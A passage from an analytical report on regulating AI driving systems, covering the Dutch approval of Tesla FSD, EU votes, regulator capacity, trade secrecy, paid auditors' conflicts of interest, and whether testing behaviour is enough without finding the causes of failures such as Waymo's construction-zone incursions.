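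Finland asked in more detail about how the system behaves. One official, Jukka Juhola, asked other regulators whether Tesla was really introducing hands-free driving on icy roads with an 80 km/h limit, and Nordic officials wondered how the system would handle moose. Traficom later examined overtaking on hilly roads with poor visibility. It was also concerned that a driver with their hands off the wheel needs an extra moment to correct a sudden mistake. It observed that a system based on deep learning may struggle in situations it has not been trained for, but also found that the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver.

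The speed objection led RDW to approve a reduction in the margin from 50% to 10% on 3 November, with a reset to zero each time the car starts, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). RDW said it had checked how the system behaved after the change and found no undesirable effect. Regulators could negotiate over the margin because it is a single readable number that people chose. Nobody could similarly ask Tesla to change how the network weighs hitting a moose against skidding, and the concern about untrained situations has led to no comparable change.

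Even a readable limit depends on the car detecting the posted speed limit correctly. If the margin applies to the detected limit, a car that reads a 50 km/h road as 70 km/h can still drive at 77 km/h, 54% over the actual limit. *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026) reports that a Belgian advocacy group, Johanna.be, recorded speeds up to 50% over the limit. Either the old setting or misread signs could explain those results.

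The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, asked RDW for the evidence itself. The nine questions in ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) include whether RDW tested the system at night, how it assessed the risk that drivers come to trust the system too much over weeks or months, and whether it knew of American investigations into red-light violations and poor camera visibility. None of the questions is about how the planner reaches a decision, so an auditor would learn little about Planner A or Planner B even from full answers.

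By late November, 12 of the 27 EU countries had accepted Tesla's assisted driving system, including Finland, which warned that snow, slush or dirty cameras may limit it. EU-wide approval needs 15 countries with 65% of the population. The first 11 had 15.5%, according to Fakti.bg's *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving*, and adding Italy leaves the total below 40%. A committee may vote on 15 December, after a delay reported in Cyprus Mail's *EU delays meeting on Tesla's assisted self-driving system* (2026). *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reported on 2 December that the European Commission had confirmed Tesla must make further safety changes before approval.

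The vote could also affect manufacturers other than Tesla. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) explains that if the Commission authorises an exemption, it must then adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the same route. ETSC objects that the committee meets behind closed doors, so evidence that outsiders have never seen could shape the ordinary rules.

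### Staff, secrets and paid assessors

RDW grants about 50,000 type approvals a year, for whole vehicles and for parts, and it spent more than 18 months on this one. Few authorities could repeat that for every release of every system. RDW treated the new speed margin as a minor change and could check it quickly. Evidence from an earlier version applies less well to a retrained network (section 8). RDW would therefore have to repeat at least part of the assessment for each retrained network, probably before it had finished studying the previous release.

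California has more companies to supervise. Thirty-six held permits to test with a driver and six to test without one, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The experiments in section 5 would require a running copy of each network, people who can build probes, and enough time to interpret the results. The DMV's option to consult outside experts helps only if the DMV uses it and the experts get access to more than a description of the network.

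Europe also has no equivalent of the NTSB to examine how such systems perform after approval, as ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* argues. Such a body can report on failures, as the NTSB did with the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin. Britain's Act provides for independent inspectors of incidents involving automated vehicles, who could do similar work there.

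Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to compensate for a regulator's limited capacity. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that in April 2025 a Tesla employee asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a certain document, and said the company could not provide more information until the matter was settled. RDW says it makes its own decisions about trade secrets. Regulators in six other countries also told Reuters they could not release test data.

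It is reasonable to keep network weights and training data secret because they are valuable, and to keep upcoming test scenarios secret because a company that knew them could train its planner to pass. But publishing a result such as "stopped for 20 cm of water in 58 of 60 runs" would give competitors nothing to copy. Oliver Carsten, a transport safety professor at the University of Leeds who has worked on European automated-driving rules, told Reuters he saw no reason why details of RDW's tests and Tesla's performance could not be public.

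A company could give an authority access to its software without publishing it. The authority could run its own experiments on the company's premises, on the release that the cars use, and take away only the measurements. This would protect the weights, but the company would still have to reveal enough about the architecture for the auditors to know which signals to remove.

Private assessors could supply the missing expertise, but they have a conflict of interest if the manufacturer chooses and pays them, as manufacturers commonly do in European vehicle testing. A two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, suggests that this conflict is serious (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Under the usual arrangement, the factories hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal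 limit when it was above it. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings, the auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

A car regulator could copy Gujarat's approach by charging manufacturers a fee and choosing the assessors itself. Rechecking the assessors' work would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same chimney, because two competent teams might disagree about what a network's internal feature represents. Behavioural tests and replays are easier to repeat, so a regulator with little expertise should rely on paid assessors more readily for those.

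### Is measured behaviour enough?

California's order and RDW's approval both rest on the view that a regulator can do its job by measuring behaviour, limiting where the system may operate and withdrawing permission when it goes wrong. Automotive Fleet reported that the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, presented the April rules as making manufacturers more accountable. Jeff Farrah, head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, welcomed them as a "clear, workable path to test and deploy", according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The rules they support seldom require anyone to establish what caused a system's behaviour, though neither man has explicitly argued that causes are irrelevant.

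Much of this view's appeal comes from the comparison with human drivers. Driving tests also measure only behaviour, and a court can suspend a licence without knowing why the driver speeds. Behaviour is also what harms people. A regulator that demanded a full explanation of every network might keep a safer-than-average system off the road for years and approve a worse one because its maker had a tidy explanation.

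Operating limits can also protect against hazards the planner misjudges. Under California's new rules, emergency officials can tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the fleet must leave or avoid it within two minutes. For a flooded street, such an order could be more reliable than any improvement to the planner, if an official knows about the water before a car reaches it.

Others think repeated failures show the need to look further. NHTSA comes closest to this in practice, since it is using its recall query on school buses to seek the causes of incidents that followed Waymo's remedy. In its letter to transport ministers, ETSC calls for independent investigation and public findings so that regulators and other manufacturers can learn from each crash. Casper and colleagues argue against relying on queries alone (section 8) and would instead give auditors access to the model.

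The construction-zone incidents are the best case for this second view. Measuring behaviour revealed the autumn incursions, but only after Waymo's cars had put workers at risk a second time. If someone outside the company had established in June which of the two possible faults each car had, they could have tested whether the remedy corrected that fault in unfamiliar closures. This might not have prevented the autumn incidents, which may have had a new cause, but it would have given the regulator something other than a few weeks without incidents on which to base its decision to allow or refuse the return to freeways.

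The comparison with human drivers also supports inspecting causes, because licensing authorities ask why a driver failed when the reason affects whether it will happen again. In Britain, a driver who has had a simple faint can usually keep driving, but one who has had an unexplained blackout must usually stop for months, because time without another blackout is the only evidence available. The same reasoning applies to a fleet returning to freeways. If Waymo can show the DMV what caused the incursions and that the cause is gone, a short period of testing may be enough. Otherwise, the testing needed is closer to the 109 days of clean driving in the earlier calculation.

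The strength of each view therefore depends on the hazard. For common situations such as red lights, a regulator can collect thousands of encounters within days, and the cars' behaviour will answer most questions. For deep water or an oddly marked closure, a clean record accumulates too slowly to show that a remedy worked, so it is worth finding the cause of the failure. A regulator that cannot find the cause can still keep the cars away from the hazard, but the service is then lost whenever it rains.
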